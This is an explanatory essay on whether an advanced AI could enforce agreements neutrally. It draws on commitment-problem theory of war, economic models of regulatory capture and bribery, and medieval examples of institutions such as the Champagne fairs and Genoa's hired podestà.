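# Could advanced AI enforce agreements neutrally without being captured?

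## Why do agreements need a third party to enforce them?

An enforcer is a third party that helps hold people, firms or states to an agreement. Courts, arbitrators, weapons inspectors and escrow agents (who hold a buyer's money until the goods arrive) do some of this work. Several researchers have proposed that an advanced AI system could do it too, even between rivals who would never accept each other's judges. Much of the doubt is about neutrality, meaning whether the system would keep applying the agreed terms once a party, or whoever runs the system, stood to gain from bending them.

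Even small deals can need an enforcer. Suppose a bicycle is worth 80 to its owner and 120 to a stranger in another town. At a price of 100, each of them gains 20, but somebody has to go first. If the buyer pays first, the seller can keep both the money and the bicycle, and end up 80 better off than by shipping it. If the seller ships first, the buyer can keep both the bicycle and the 100. The sale can fall through even if neither person is especially dishonest, because each can see that the other would gain by cheating.

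Economists and political scientists call it a commitment problem when a deal that all sides prefer fails because at least one of them would later gain by breaking it. The buyer and seller lack a credible commitment, which is a promise that others can rely on because whoever made it cannot break it or would not gain by doing so. Better information would not save the sale, since they already understand each other. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines commitment in nearly these terms, and calls it credible when the other actors believe that the promise will hold.

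A conditional promise, to pay if and only if the bicycle arrives, would save the bicycle sale. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the value of such promises with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both do better if neither cheats than if both do. If one player can bind itself to cooperate exactly when the other does, the other does best by cooperating too. The paper adds that a single party usually finds conditional promises much harder to construct than unconditional commitments, such as burning one's boats before a battle.

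### Reputation, bonds and enforcers

Repeated dealing solves many commitment problems without outside help. A dealer who earns 20 on each honest sale, and could gain an extra 80 by cheating once, will stay honest if cheating would mean losing more than four future sales. Reputation gives the dealer the same reason to be honest with strangers, because other customers hear about the cheating. Dafoe and colleagues describe reputation as an asset that a trader puts up as collateral.

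The prospect of future deals does not keep a dealer honest if the dealer is about to retire, or if a single deal is worth more than all the later ones together. It also fails when cheating leaves the victim unable to deal again. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives the example of two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but who each prefer mutual peace to an open gunfight. However long they expect to share the town, the prospect of future dealings cannot protect them, because whoever trusts wrongly is dead and cannot retaliate, so they need a sheriff to enforce the peace.

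A bond is the second remedy. The seller deposits 100 and loses it if the bicycle never arrives, which makes cheating unprofitable. Rulers used to secure agreements in a similar way, by leaving a son at a rival's court as a hostage. But if the buyer holds the deposit, the buyer can take delivery, claim the bicycle never arrived, and keep both it and the deposit. So the parties look for someone with no stake in the sale to hold the money, and that person acts as a third-party enforcer.

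An enforcer may do up to three jobs. It finds out what happened (did the bicycle arrive, and in what state?). It judges the facts against the terms (does a bent wheel count as "good condition"?). It carries out the consequence, here by releasing the deposit to one side or the other. A court with bailiffs does all three, but many enforcers do only one or two. An inspector, for example, may report what happened and leave the response to the parties.

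An AI system could easily end up with only one of the jobs of establishing facts, judging disputes and enforcing rulings. A model that reads contracts and evidence can judge a dispute soundly while relying on other people's cameras, documents and testimony, and without controlling any money or weapons. A simple program can release a payment on a set date without judging anything. Leskelä, in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, distinguishes a central system that only verifies whether commitments are sincere from one that punishes whoever breaks the rules, and expects wary parties to accept the verifier more readily. That seems right, but a verifier that can't punish anyone only helps if the parties, or others who deal with them, will act on its findings.

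Which job is hardest depends on the agreement. In the bicycle sale, imposing the consequence is easy once somebody has established the facts. With a ban on secret weapons laboratories, most of the difficulty is in finding out whether anyone has broken it. If a great power openly breaks a treaty, everyone knows what happened, but it is unclear who can do anything about it.

### Neutrality and capture

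Neutrality means applying the agreed terms so that the result would be the same if the parties swapped places. One way to test this is to swap the names in the file, leave the facts unchanged, and check whether each party now gets the outcome the other got before. An enforcer is captured when a party, an owner or an outsider influences it to depart from the agreed terms in someone's favour. A bribe is the obvious form, but a threat also counts, as does a quiet change to an AI system's instructions by the company that runs it.

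Enforcers can also fail without being captured, and those failures call for different remedies. An arbitrator might misread a shipping date, which is an honest error. An arbitrator who habitually believes whichever party speaks first is not neutral, but nobody is profiting from that bias and working to maintain it. Appeals and second opinions deal fairly well with these failures. They do less against capture, because whoever captured the first judge has the same reason to try to capture the second. In a single case, error and capture can look identical, because an arbitrator could get the date wrong by mistake or because someone paid for it.

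Drift is a slow change in how an enforcer interprets an agreement's terms, without pressure from anyone. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) takes this risk seriously for AI systems that must keep learning about the world, since new experience might change their values as well as their knowledge. It suggests referring hard cases to a freshly reset copy of the original system, or taking a majority vote among many copies with slightly different histories.

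An enforcer that faithfully applies an unfair contract is still neutral in the sense used here. The online essay *Freeing Thucydides*, which argues for AI enforcement between great powers, concedes that a settlement serves whoever holds power when the parties make it, and that bad goals could become permanent that way. Safeguards against this have to be part of the agreement itself, and Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposes some for early bargains about a world with human-level AI. The parties would have to show that they understand the deal, a cap would limit how much of their future resources they could stake, and deals that were clearly misconceived when they were made could be voided.

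### War as a commitment problem

The gunslingers' predicament matters most between states, which have no higher authority to enforce their agreements. Fearon asks why states fight at all. War is costly, so both sides would have done better to agree beforehand on whatever division of territory or influence it produces. In his example, two players are dividing $100, and each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of taking it all. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each of them more than that. In general, suppose a prize is worth 1, side A would win it with probability *p*, and war costs the sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>. Then any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub> is better for both sides than war, assuming neither likes gambling for its own sake.

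Fearon finds two serious explanations for why rational states fail to reach a bargain in that range. The first is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to bluff about it. The second is a commitment problem, in which states have all the information they need but cannot trust each other to keep the deal. He allows that some prizes, such as a throne, might be impossible to divide, but doubts that this explains much. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that indivisible prizes are a commitment problem too. Two claimants to a throne could avoid a war by drawing lots, with odds that match their chances of winning it, but the loser of the draw could fight anyway. Powell compares this to arbitration in a contract dispute, which is of little use if the losing party can ignore the award.

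The version most relevant to enforcement involves shifting power. A rising state would gladly promise to stay moderate if its rival refrains from attacking now, but nothing holds it to that promise once it has grown strong. In Fearon's account, the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded.

In a simple example, two sides dispute a prize that yields 1 a year for two years. The rising side would win a war today with probability 0.3 and a war next year with probability 0.9. A war today decides who gets the prize in both years, and any war reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

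| | Declining side | Rising side |
|---|---|---|
| War today | 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3 | 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 |
| Peace with no enforcer | at most 1.0 | 1.0 or more |
| Enforced split | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The rising side can credibly offer at most 1.0, the figure in the middle row. It can hand over the whole of the first year's yield, but in the second year the declining side would get nothing from fighting (a 0.1 chance of winning 1, minus the 0.1 lost by fighting), so the rising side can demand everything. This follows Fearon's model, in which the rising state sets the terms. Powell assumes only that the rising side will never settle for less than the 0.8 it could get by fighting in the second year, which leaves up to 0.2 for the declining side and raises the maximum offer to 1.2. Either way, the declining side prefers the 1.3 it gets by attacking today, so it attacks, although the split in the bottom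 row would have left both sides better off.

Powell's general condition is that bargaining fails in this way when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what is left of the prize after each side takes what it could secure by force. Here the rising side can secure 0.5 by force today and 0.8 next year, a shift of 0.3, while the surplus is 2 − 1.8, or 0.2. If power shifted more slowly, no enforcer would be needed. For example, if the rising side's chance next year were only 0.5, the declining side could count on 0.4 in year two by threatening to fight. It could then get up to 1.4 in total from an unenforced peace and would have no reason to attack.

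The example also shows how strong the enforcer has to be. Suppose the declining side takes all of year one and 0.4 of year two. In year two, the rising side is due 0.6 but could grab 1.0, so the enforcer must be able to penalize a breach by more than 0.4. The rising side would therefore pay up to 0.4 to have the enforcer ignore a breach, which is the starting point for the economic theory of bribery. In year one, however, the rising side benefits from being bound, because its freedom to cheat later would bring on a war that leaves it with 0.5 instead of 0.6.

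It is hard to say how often wars start this way. Fearon's main example is 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. A Russian promise to hold back in the Balkans would have been so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. Fearon doubts that this problem caused the war by itself, but thinks it made German leaders more willing to risk one. He sees a similar problem behind the Winter War of 1939, when Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union partly because it could not trust Stalin not to use them to press for more.

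Powell's best evidence that private information doesn't fully explain war is that after Hitler occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia, Britain became surer of what it was dealing with, yet war became more likely. If uncertainty had been the only cause, learning more should have made war less likely. The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies both of Fearon's mechanisms to the present and finds a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligent AI, mostly because of commitment problems. Such a system would shift power about as far and as fast as one can imagine.

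People who propose AI as the enforcer mostly cite its speed, its cost, its ability to keep secrets and the chance to inspect how it works. Dafoe and colleagues suggested in 2020 that AI could act as a "trustworthy mediator" between parties with reasons to deceive each other. Hammond and colleagues point out that an AI system could commit to erasing whatever a party reveals to it, which no human inspector can do, and could act on conditions too intricate for an ordinary contract. Finnveden and colleagues consider AI that does any relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and thinks much faster. They argue that rivals could design such a system together, test it in simulated crises, perhaps read its thoughts directly, and then give it the power to enforce their compromise. *Freeing Thucydides*, which credits its core idea to Buck Shlegeris, calls for an AI that can detect and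 punish cheating between great powers while safely receiving their secrets. Leskelä is more doubtful about inspection and cost, because systems produced by large-scale training may stay as hard to read as brains, and an arbitrator clever enough to see through its clients could cost more to run than their agreements are worth. Hammond and colleagues add that the power to make promises binding also makes threats more credible and mistakes harder to undo.

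## What makes an enforcer open to capture, and what does prevention cost?

In the two-year example above, the rising side would pay up to 0.4 to have the enforcer ignore a breach. Any enforcer whose rulings matter could sell favorable treatment like this. Since the 1970s, economists have studied who buys it and how much it costs to make the enforcer refuse. They mostly had regulators and police officers in mind, but much of the arithmetic applies to anyone who judges between parties with money at stake.

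### Why small groups win over regulators

The modern theory of capture goes back to George Stigler's *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), which argued that industries as a rule obtain the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly for their benefit. One of his examples was the American quota on oil imports, which cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. That was roughly $25 for each of some 200 million people, too little to make it worth studying oil quotas, let alone campaigning against them. Refiners, however, gained enough from the quota to justify a serious campaign. A legislator who turned down ten such industries would face ten well-funded efforts to elect somebody else, and would get little thanks from voters who had never followed the issue.

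Stigler also looked at weight limits on trucks, which were taking short-haul freight from the railways around 1930. Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railway stations, and so competed with the trains, but allowed 14,000 pounds for trucks that served only one. Across the country, limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks and where rail journeys were long enough that trucks were little threat to the railways.

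His evidence elsewhere was weaker. When he tried to predict how early each state would license occupations such as barbers and dentists, more than half of the coefficients were statistically insignificant, and he called the results "not robust". An essay in ProMarket, written for the article's fiftieth anniversary, rejects the general claim. It argues that regulators' own beliefs about whether a rule will do good nearly always matter, and that researchers should study the sources of those beliefs more closely. If that is right, a party can sway an enforcer without paying it, by being its main source of information.

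In Stigler's article, states with a lot of livestock began licensing vets later than other states. The vets' customers were livestock farmers, a well-defined group with a reason to resist. This may be the article's most useful detail for agreements between a few parties. A treaty between two rivals is similar, since each side would notice a favour to the other and fight it. An agreement between one company and ten million customers is much closer to the oil quota.

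### The price of an honest enforcer

Stigler thought it useless to preach to captured commissioners and suggested rewarding them on a basis unrelated to what they did for the industry. In *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers*, Becker and Stigler (1974) proposed paying enforcers enough that they would refuse bribes rather than risk losing their jobs.

Call the bribe *b* and the chance of detection *q*. Let *R* be the present value of everything the official would lose by dismissal, meaning future pay and pension beyond what another job would bring. An honest official keeps *R*. A corrupt one has *b* + *R* if nobody notices, which happens with probability 1 − *q*, and otherwise loses both. Honesty pays at least as well when *R* ≥ (1 − *q*)(*b* + *R*), which rearranges to

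*R* ≥ *b*(1 − *q*)/*q*.

For a bribe of 1 million, the condition gives these figures:

| Chance of detection | *R* needed | Extra pay per year, at 5% interest |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99 million | 4.95 million |
| 0.1 | 9 million | 450,000 |
| 0.5 | 1 million | 50,000 |
| 0.9 | about 111,000 | about 5,600 |

The last column comes from working backwards through a career. In the final year the official has no future in the job, so the whole of *R* has to be waiting at the end, say as a pension that dismissal would forfeit. Earlier on, the prospect of that pension already does most of the deterring, and pay only has to beat the outside wage by about the interest on *R*. (An AI system has no pension to lose, so there *R* would have to belong to whoever runs it.)

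Audits can therefore replace much of an official's pay. Raising the chance of detection from 0.1 to 0.5 saves 400,000 a year in pay per official, so audits that achieve this for less save money overall. An ordinary salary is enough when detection is nearly certain, but even very high pay achieves little without audits.

Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003), in *The Role of Wages and Auditing during a Crackdown on Corruption*, found a similar pattern in the public hospitals of Buenos Aires. The prices hospitals paid for basic supplies fell by 15% in the first nine months of a crackdown in 1996–97, then gradually rose to 10% below their original level. Higher wages made no difference while auditing was most intense, but were associated with lower prices once auditing eased to a moderate level.

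Ghana doubled its police officers' salaries in 2010, partly to reduce bribery on the roads, while neighbouring countries left police pay alone. In *Do higher salaries lower petty corruption?*, Foltz and Opoku-Agyemang compared the bribes that truck drivers paid in these countries on more than 2,100 trips. They found that after the raise, Ghanaian police put more effort into collecting bribes and took more money in total. A low chance of detection could explain why the raise failed to stop the bribes, but not why they went up. The result counts against Rasmusen's (1992) suggestion that well-paid people steal less because they want the extra money less. *Money matters*, a study of public sector wages, calls the evidence that better pay reduces corruption "surprisingly weak".

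In theory, the employer can recover the cost of high wages by charging an entrance fee, as Becker and Stigler proposed. If a job is worth 9 million more than the alternatives, candidates would pay up to 9 million to get it. But few inspectors have that much money, and whoever holds the fee gains by dismissing an honest official on a false charge. The bicycle buyer who held the seller's deposit had the same temptation.

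Becker and Stigler also proposed making enforcers partners of the victims in claiming compensation. An enforcer who would collect an entire fine of 100 has no reason to drop the case for a bribe of 50. But that enforcer profits from every conviction, deserved or not, so few parties would accept such a judge as neutral.

Preventing all bribery may cost more than it is worth. In *Corruption and Optimal Law Enforcement*, Polinsky and Shavell point out that a bribe weakens deterrence because it is smaller than the penalty it replaces, and that higher penalties may not restore the lost deterrence. Spending money to detect bribery can then be worthwhile, but they find that the best policy may still leave some corruption in place. Catching even a few bribes helps, because a violator who pays one also risks being punished for it. This is reasonable advice for traffic police, who handle thousands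 of small cases, but less reassuring for a treaty in which one corrupt ruling could decide everything.

### Supervisors who hide evidence

The bribery condition takes the chance of detection as given, but often only the official knows there was anything to report. In the working paper *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1985, final version 1986), Tirole modelled organisations in which a supervisor and the person they supervise can collude against their boss. Such collusion can greatly reduce both the supervisor's effort and the information that reaches the boss.

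Suppose a city pays a contractor 100 million for a bridge that may cost either 90 or 100 million to build. If the city's engineer finds proof of the lower cost, the city will cut the price by 10 million, so the contractor would pay the engineer up to 10 million to hide the proof. To prevent this, the city has to offer a reward for the proof that is worth at least as much to the engineer as the bribe. Secret money is awkward to spend, so a bribe of 10 million may be worth only 6 million to the engineer. A reward of 6 million is then enough, and the city saves 4 million from the discovery instead of 10.

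Prevention can cost even more because the engineer's income now depends on whether they happen to find proof, and someone who dislikes risk will want compensation for it. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) describes this trade-off in Tirole's model, where a contract that rules out collusion leaves a cautious supervisor bearing more risk.

The contractor might also pay the engineer in advance not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006), in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, added this possibility to Tirole's model and showed that the boss can ignore it when supervision is cheap and likely to turn something up, because an engineer who agreed not to look would give up a good chance of the reward.

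Jean-Jacques Laffont and Tirole applied the model to regulation in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1991). Their main remedy is to reduce what an interest group stands to win. The city could reimburse the contractor's actual costs and let it keep only 40% of any saving below 100 million. Concealing the lower cost would then be worth 4 million instead of 10, and the engineer's reward could shrink in proportion. One drawback is that the contractor would have less reason to build cheaply, because it would keep only 40 cents of every dollar it saved. Economists call this a low-powered incentive.

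In Laffont and Tirole's model, an interest group has more power over a regulator when it benefits from inefficient regulation of the kind that depends on the authorities not knowing what the industry knows. They therefore disagree with the simpler view that the highest bidder captures the regulator. Their result makes sense if a supervisor can hide evidence but can't forge it, because a group can then bribe the supervisor only to stay silent, which is no use to a group that wants the evidence disclosed.

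The same reasoning can favour giving an enforcer less discretion. An arbitrator who may set a penalty anywhere between 0 and 100 can sell a favour worth up to 100. If the contract fixes the penalty at 30, the largest favour is worth 30, and with a 0.1 chance of detection the required *R* falls from 900 to 270. But a flat penalty punishes trivial lapses too harshly and fails to deter a party that would gain 50 by cheating. The parties also cannot lower the penalty indefinitely, because it deters nobody unless it exceeds the gain from a breach. In the two-year example they could not reduce it below 0.4, so a bribe of nearly that size would remain possible.

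### Enforcers that nobody can dismiss

Wages and audits only work if somebody can fire the enforcer, and there may be nobody who can fire a government. Weingast (1995), in *The Economic Role of Political Institutions*, argues that thriving markets need political institutions that limit the state's ability to confiscate wealth. A state strong enough to protect property and enforce contracts is also strong enough to seize what it protects, a problem economists often call Weingast's dilemma. In the terms used above, nobody can catch and dismiss the state, so *q* is zero and no salary is high enough. A ruler may still hold back out of self-interest if seizing 100 today would destroy future taxes worth 150. That restraint disappears when the ruler is losing a war and doesn't expect to collect those taxes.

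Weingast's remedy is a kind of federalism, which he credits with much of the economic growth in England and the United States. Provinces control most economic policy, while the national government mainly regulates trade between them. A province that plunders its merchants then risks losing them to a neighboring province. Ballotpedia's *Market preserving federalism* reports that the scholars Jonathan Rodden and Susan Rose-Ackerman question this theory. Even if the theory is right, something has to stop the national government from taking the provinces' powers.

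*Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (Acemoglu 2002; published as an article in 2003) explains why rulers and subjects can't simply bargain their way to better policies. The theorem in the title holds that, if bargaining were costless, people would agree on efficient policies whoever held power, and compensate the losers. Suppose a ruler extracts 10 a year from an economy and his policies keep it 30 poorer than it could be. His subjects would gladly pay him 20 a year for better policies. But if he stays in power, he can take the 20 and go back to the old policies, and if he steps down, they can stop paying. Acemoglu argues that those who hold political power cannot bind their future actions, because no outside agency has the force to make them keep their promises. An all-powerful enforcer could not bind itself to stay neutral for the same reason.

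*The Political Coase Theorem* (Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas, 2014) tested the idea in a laboratory game by varying how far players could commit. Better commitment led to better outcomes, as the theory predicts, though players with little ability to commit cooperated more than the model predicted. Only large improvements in commitment significantly affected the players' total gains. If governments behave anything like laboratory subjects, which is far from certain, loosely binding a powerful enforcer might achieve little.

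### Who guards the guardians?

If every guard needs a guard, the chain never ends. Leonid Hurwicz, who shared the 2007 Nobel prize in economics, devoted his prize lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), to this problem. He observed that "an infinity of guardians is not usually available", but he did not think the situation hopeless. Some rules need no guard, as when spikes slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. And some people won't take bribes. Hurwicz calls them "intervenors" if they also have the standing or power to keep others honest, and he thinks such people exist but are perhaps rare.

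Someone still has to find these people, and very high pay might attract the wrong ones and put off the right ones. University of Technology Sydney's *Honesty may be more efficient than incentives in organisations* (2026) summarises research suggesting that fixed salaries may work better in jobs that depend on judgement and truthfulness, because heavy use of incentives signals distrust and can weaken honesty.

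Hurwicz argues that self-interest can also be enough to motivate people to stop corruption. He describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a percentage to their supervisors, who passed a percentage to theirs. Higher judicial officials ended it with a sting operation, which advanced their careers and protected them from blame. In a democracy, voters can also act against corruption by voting out the supervisors of corrupt officials. But in Stigler's account, voters didn't find it worthwhile to learn about oil quotas, and many acts of capture are too small or too technical to provoke the "aroused public" that Hurwicz mentions.

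Hurwicz also suggests a circle of three guards. Guard 1 protects the treasure, guard 2 watches guard 1, guard 3 watches guard 2, and guard 1 watches guard 3, so everyone is watched without a fourth guard. He says the circle works if being watched is enough to make a guard honest, but that assumes most of what the circle is supposed to achieve.

To test it against the bribery condition, suppose the treasure is worth 1 million, each guard's job is worth 1 million, and an honest watcher catches a thief half the time. As the table shows, guard 1 gains nothing by stealing alone. Bribing guard 2 doesn't help either, because guard 3 is still watching. Guard 2 has an even chance of losing both the bribe and the job, and so would want the whole million. But if all three join in, each guard's watcher is part of the plot, so the chance of detection falls to zero and they can split the treasure. A straight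 chain with an honest person at the top would do better, because guard 3 would still be at risk and would demand too large a bribe.

A reward for informing could break up the ring, since a guard whose share is a third of a million would rather report the others for half a million. However, someone outside the circle has to fund that reward and be able to dismiss the thieves. Mutual monitoring makes it harder for one or two guards to cheat, but it still requires an outsider with both a reason and the power to act.

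In an agreement between two rivals, the obvious outsiders to watch the enforcer are the rivals themselves, who have far more at stake than Hurwicz's voters. Each will object to rulings against it and keep quiet about favours, so together they should report bias in either direction, along with many false alarms. They also need a workable way to remove the enforcer. If either can remove it alone, the loser of each dispute will threaten to do so, but if both must agree, the side that benefits from the bias can refuse. Even then, an enforcer with more force than both of them could ignore the dismissal, which would leave them in the position of Acemoglu's subjects.

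## How did medieval merchants and cities keep their judges neutral?

The parties can dismiss an enforcer that is too weak to defy them. Economic historians have described medieval arrangements that kept order with very little force: a judge at the Champagne fairs who only kept records, a hired governor of Genoa whose soldiers were no match for the city's clans, and a network of Jewish traders who had no enforcer and policed each other. Other historians dispute much of this and doubt that the judge at the fairs existed.

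### The judge who only kept records

For much of the thirteenth century, the fairs of Champagne, in what is now north-eastern France, were the centre of European long-distance trade. Merchants there often agreed to deliver goods later, and a cheat could be far away before the victim found out. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how a judge could help when nobody could seize the cheat's property.

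In their model, no two traders ever meet twice, and nobody can observe how a new partner has behaved before. Without some institution, everyone would cheat. The judge changes this in six steps:

1. Before a deal, each trader pays the judge to learn whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. They trade, honestly or not.
3. A victim may complain, at a further cost, but only after having paid for the check in step 1.
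4. The judge awards damages if the complaint is valid.
5. The cheat decides whether to pay.
6. The judge records any unpaid judgment permanently, and from then on nobody who checks will deal honestly with that trader.

Suppose an honest deal earns each trader 10, cheating an honest partner earns 30, a check costs 2 and a complaint costs 5. Each deal is worth only 80% as much to a trader as the one before. After paying for the check, a trader in good standing nets 8 per deal, so all future deals together are worth 32 (8 × 0.8/0.2). Damages must be at least 20, or traders would gain by cheating and then settling. They must also cover the 5 it costs to complain, but they can't exceed 32, because a cheat would leave the fairs for good rather than pay more. Any award between 20 and 32 keeps everyone honest. If trade were less frequent, so that each deal was worth only 70% of the one before, future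 deals would be worth less than 19, so no award would work.

In general, let an honest deal earn 1 and cheating earn *α*, let a check cost *Q* and a complaint *C*, and let *δ* be the discount factor (0.8 above). If damages *J* cost the loser exactly what the victim receives, the system works when

(1 − *Q*)*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ *J* ≥ the larger of *α* − 1 and *C*.

The rule in step 3 gives traders a selfish reason to pay for checks. Anyone who skipped the check would have no right to complain, so the other trader would cheat them.

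A judge with this much influence over reputations could threaten to report an honest trader as a debtor unless the trader paid a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that honest judging can survive this threat even if victims have no way to warn anyone. Their result depends on traders expecting that anyone who pays once will face the same demand forever and never profit from the fairs again. A trader who has paid has no future profits to lose, and does best to cheat the next partner and refuse to pay damages. Paying the bribe therefore brings in 28 (30 from cheating, minus 2 for the check), less the bribe, while refusing means missing one deal but keeping the 32 from later ones. So traders refuse, and a judge who makes the threat only loses a fee. In symbols, the condition is that *α* − *Q* must be no larger than (1 − *Q*)*δ*/(1 − *δ*).

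The proof shows that honesty can last if everyone holds the right expectations, but not that it will. It also covers only one kind of corruption. A trader who really has an unpaid judgment could earn 28 by cheating again and share that with the judge in return for a clean report. Milgrom and colleagues think such bribes are probably the hardest to deter, and they leave the problem unsolved. The bridge contractor and the city's engineer were in the same position as this trader and judge.

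### Who really judged at the fairs?

Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) re-examined the historical evidence in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?* and concluded that the fairs had no private judges. The fair-wardens, whom Milgrom and colleagues had taken for private judges, were officials of the counts of Champagne. By the 1260s they could confiscate goods, impose fines and imprison people. Merchants could also use the count's ordinary courts, the courts of the fair towns, or church courts. At one fair, a priory's court was so popular that it sat until midnight on the last day of its jurisdiction.

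Edwards and Ogilvie argue that this competition gave the courts a reason to be impartial. Fees were the town courts' only regular income, and foreign merchants sometimes chose these courts over the count's. That choice is decent evidence that the merchants expected fair treatment, although a court that depends on fees might also attract business by favouring whoever brings the case.

They attribute the counts' own restraint to the fairs' revenue, which was so large that the counts didn't need to sell privileges to favoured merchants, and to the lack of powerful local traders in the fair towns who could lobby for such privileges. When a French nobleman robbed some moneychangers on their way to a fair in 1148, the count demanded compensation for them and complained that such attacks would ruin "my fairs".

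This lasted until the county passed to the French crown in 1285. Philip IV wanted money and was in conflict with Flanders. In 1291 his officials arrested Italian merchants and released them only for large payments. In January 1297 they arrested every Flemish merchant at the Lagny fair and sold their goods for the king's benefit. Tax revenue from the other five fairs fell from 8,383 livres in 1296 to 3,320 in 1298–99, and to 1,760 around 1310. An older account dates the decline to about 1260, but revenue at the only fair with early figures doubled between 1212 and the 1270s. Wider European warfare later made recovery impossible, but the timing of the first collapse fits the king's seizures well, and Weingast's dilemma predicts this kind of failure.

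The two accounts are closer than they seem from the argument over private judges. Milgrom and colleagues called their model a stylization, allowed that a local lord might appoint the judges, and knew that the fair authorities jailed cheats caught on the spot. They wanted to explain how a merchant could be made to pay after going home. Edwards and Ogilvie find little sign that the wardens used bans from the fairs to enforce contracts before 1260, and later bans often failed. In one case, the London authorities stalled the wardens for seven years over a debt. Yet Edwards and Ogilvie also argue that earlier debtors paid because a defaulter would have had to stay away from the fairs permanently and lose the profits. This is the same threat as in step 6, except that public courts do the judging.

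The broader idea that merchants ran their own legal system has less support. Edwards and Ogilvie report that legal historians have found no commercial code that all of medieval Europe accepted. Kadens, in *The Medieval Law Merchant*, calls the story a myth and argues that medieval commerce had little room or need for a specialized law. So the record-keeping judge is best read as a proof that such an enforcer could work, and the fairs as a loose illustration.

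### The hired governor of Genoa

Genoa's leading clans, the Manecianos and the Carmadinos, shared power through elected consuls but fought civil wars in 1164–69 and 1189–94. Then the German emperor demanded the city's help in attacking Sicily, and the Carmadinos refused to take part under the consular system. Greif's *Building a State* describes how the city solved this by hiring an outsider, called a podestà, to serve as its military leader, judge and administrator, usually for one year.

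Genoa's first podestà was loyal to the emperor, so the city could easily have ended up with an enforcer who served a foreign ruler. That podestà died during the Sicilian campaign, and the Genoese chose his successor without asking the emperor. The emperor threatened to treat them as rebels, but they kept making their own appointments.

Strict rules kept the podestà from forming ties in Genoa. Neither he nor his close relatives could socialize with the Genoese, marry there, buy property or do business. He moved between the clans' quarters until the city built him a residence. A council drawn from different districts chose his successor under his supervision. At the end of his term he had to stay for fifteen days while auditors examined his conduct and fined him for any breach of the rules. He and his soldiers then had to leave and could not return for several years. Many Italian cities hired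 podestàs, so a man who behaved well could hope for a post elsewhere.

In Greif's account, the rules worked because of a balance of force. Suppose two clans each have a strength of 10, the podestà has 4, and allies' strengths add up in a fight. If one clan attacks the other, the victim and the podestà together have 14 and should win, so neither clan gains by attacking. The victim has to join in because the podestà won't fight alone. The podestà can't seize the city because either clan could beat him.

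The podestà could still take a bribe to join the attacker. But after they won, he would face a clan with more than twice his strength and no rival left to restrain it. The clan would have little reason to pay him much, since it could easily defeat him. The city paid him well if no clan dominated at the end of his term, so he would do better to stay loyal. Unlike in Becker and Stigler's scheme, even an undetectable bribe would fail here, because the clan couldn't credibly promise to pay it. Paying in advance wouldn't solve this, since the podestà could keep the money and defend the other side. A marriage or a shared business might have made the clan's promise credible, so the rules against local ties had a clear purpose.

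Genoa's podestà system lasted from 1194 to 1339, and no podestà ever tried to take over the city. Long-distance trade grew by at least 6% a year between 1191 and 1214, up from 3% a year over the previous three decades. But the podestà had no reason to weaken the clans, which continued to fortify their houses and recruit followers. As Genoa grew richer, the clans had more to gain by controlling it, and newly wealthy families formed armed factions of their own. In the example, if one clan's strength rises to 15 while the other's stays at 10, the stronger clan's attack succeeds even if the podestà sides with the defenders. Genoa had thirty-nine revolts and civil wars in the two centuries after 1339.

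Historians disagree about why the podestà kept the peace for as long as he did. Vito Vitale saw him as a professional administrator in a city whose clans cooperated because it was profitable. Others, such as Heers, credit his soldiers. Greif objects that the profits of cooperation hadn't prevented civil war under the consuls, and that a podestà with enough soldiers to impose peace could have made himself dictator. His own theory explains both points and fits the rules closely. But the evidence for it is mostly this fit, because no document records a clan deciding against a bribe for the reasons he gives. The trade figures show that peace was good for business, but they are little help in working out what caused the peace.

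Pisa also had a podestà from 1190, but by 1199 one clan, the Visconti, had regained control of the city and with it the office. Pisa appointed no outsiders until after a war between its leading clans in 1237. So the office did little by itself, and the result depended on who held it and who chose him.

### Traders who policed each other

The Maghribi traders were Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa who worked across the Muslim Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They shipped goods to agents overseas, who could easily steal some of the proceeds and blame a bad market. Much of what historians know about them comes from letters and other papers that survived in a synagogue storeroom in Fustat, now part of Cairo.

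Greif (1989), in *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade*, argued that the Maghribi traders kept their agents honest through a "coalition", in which an agent who cheated one member could expect to lose work from all of them. Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, explains that as long as everyone expected the boycott, joining it was in each merchant's own interest, even if the merchant had lost nothing and the cheat was good at the job. A known cheat had less to lose by cheating again because, unlike an honest agent, they couldn't find work with other merchants if their employer went bankrupt. A merchant who hired the cheat would therefore have to pay more to keep them honest.

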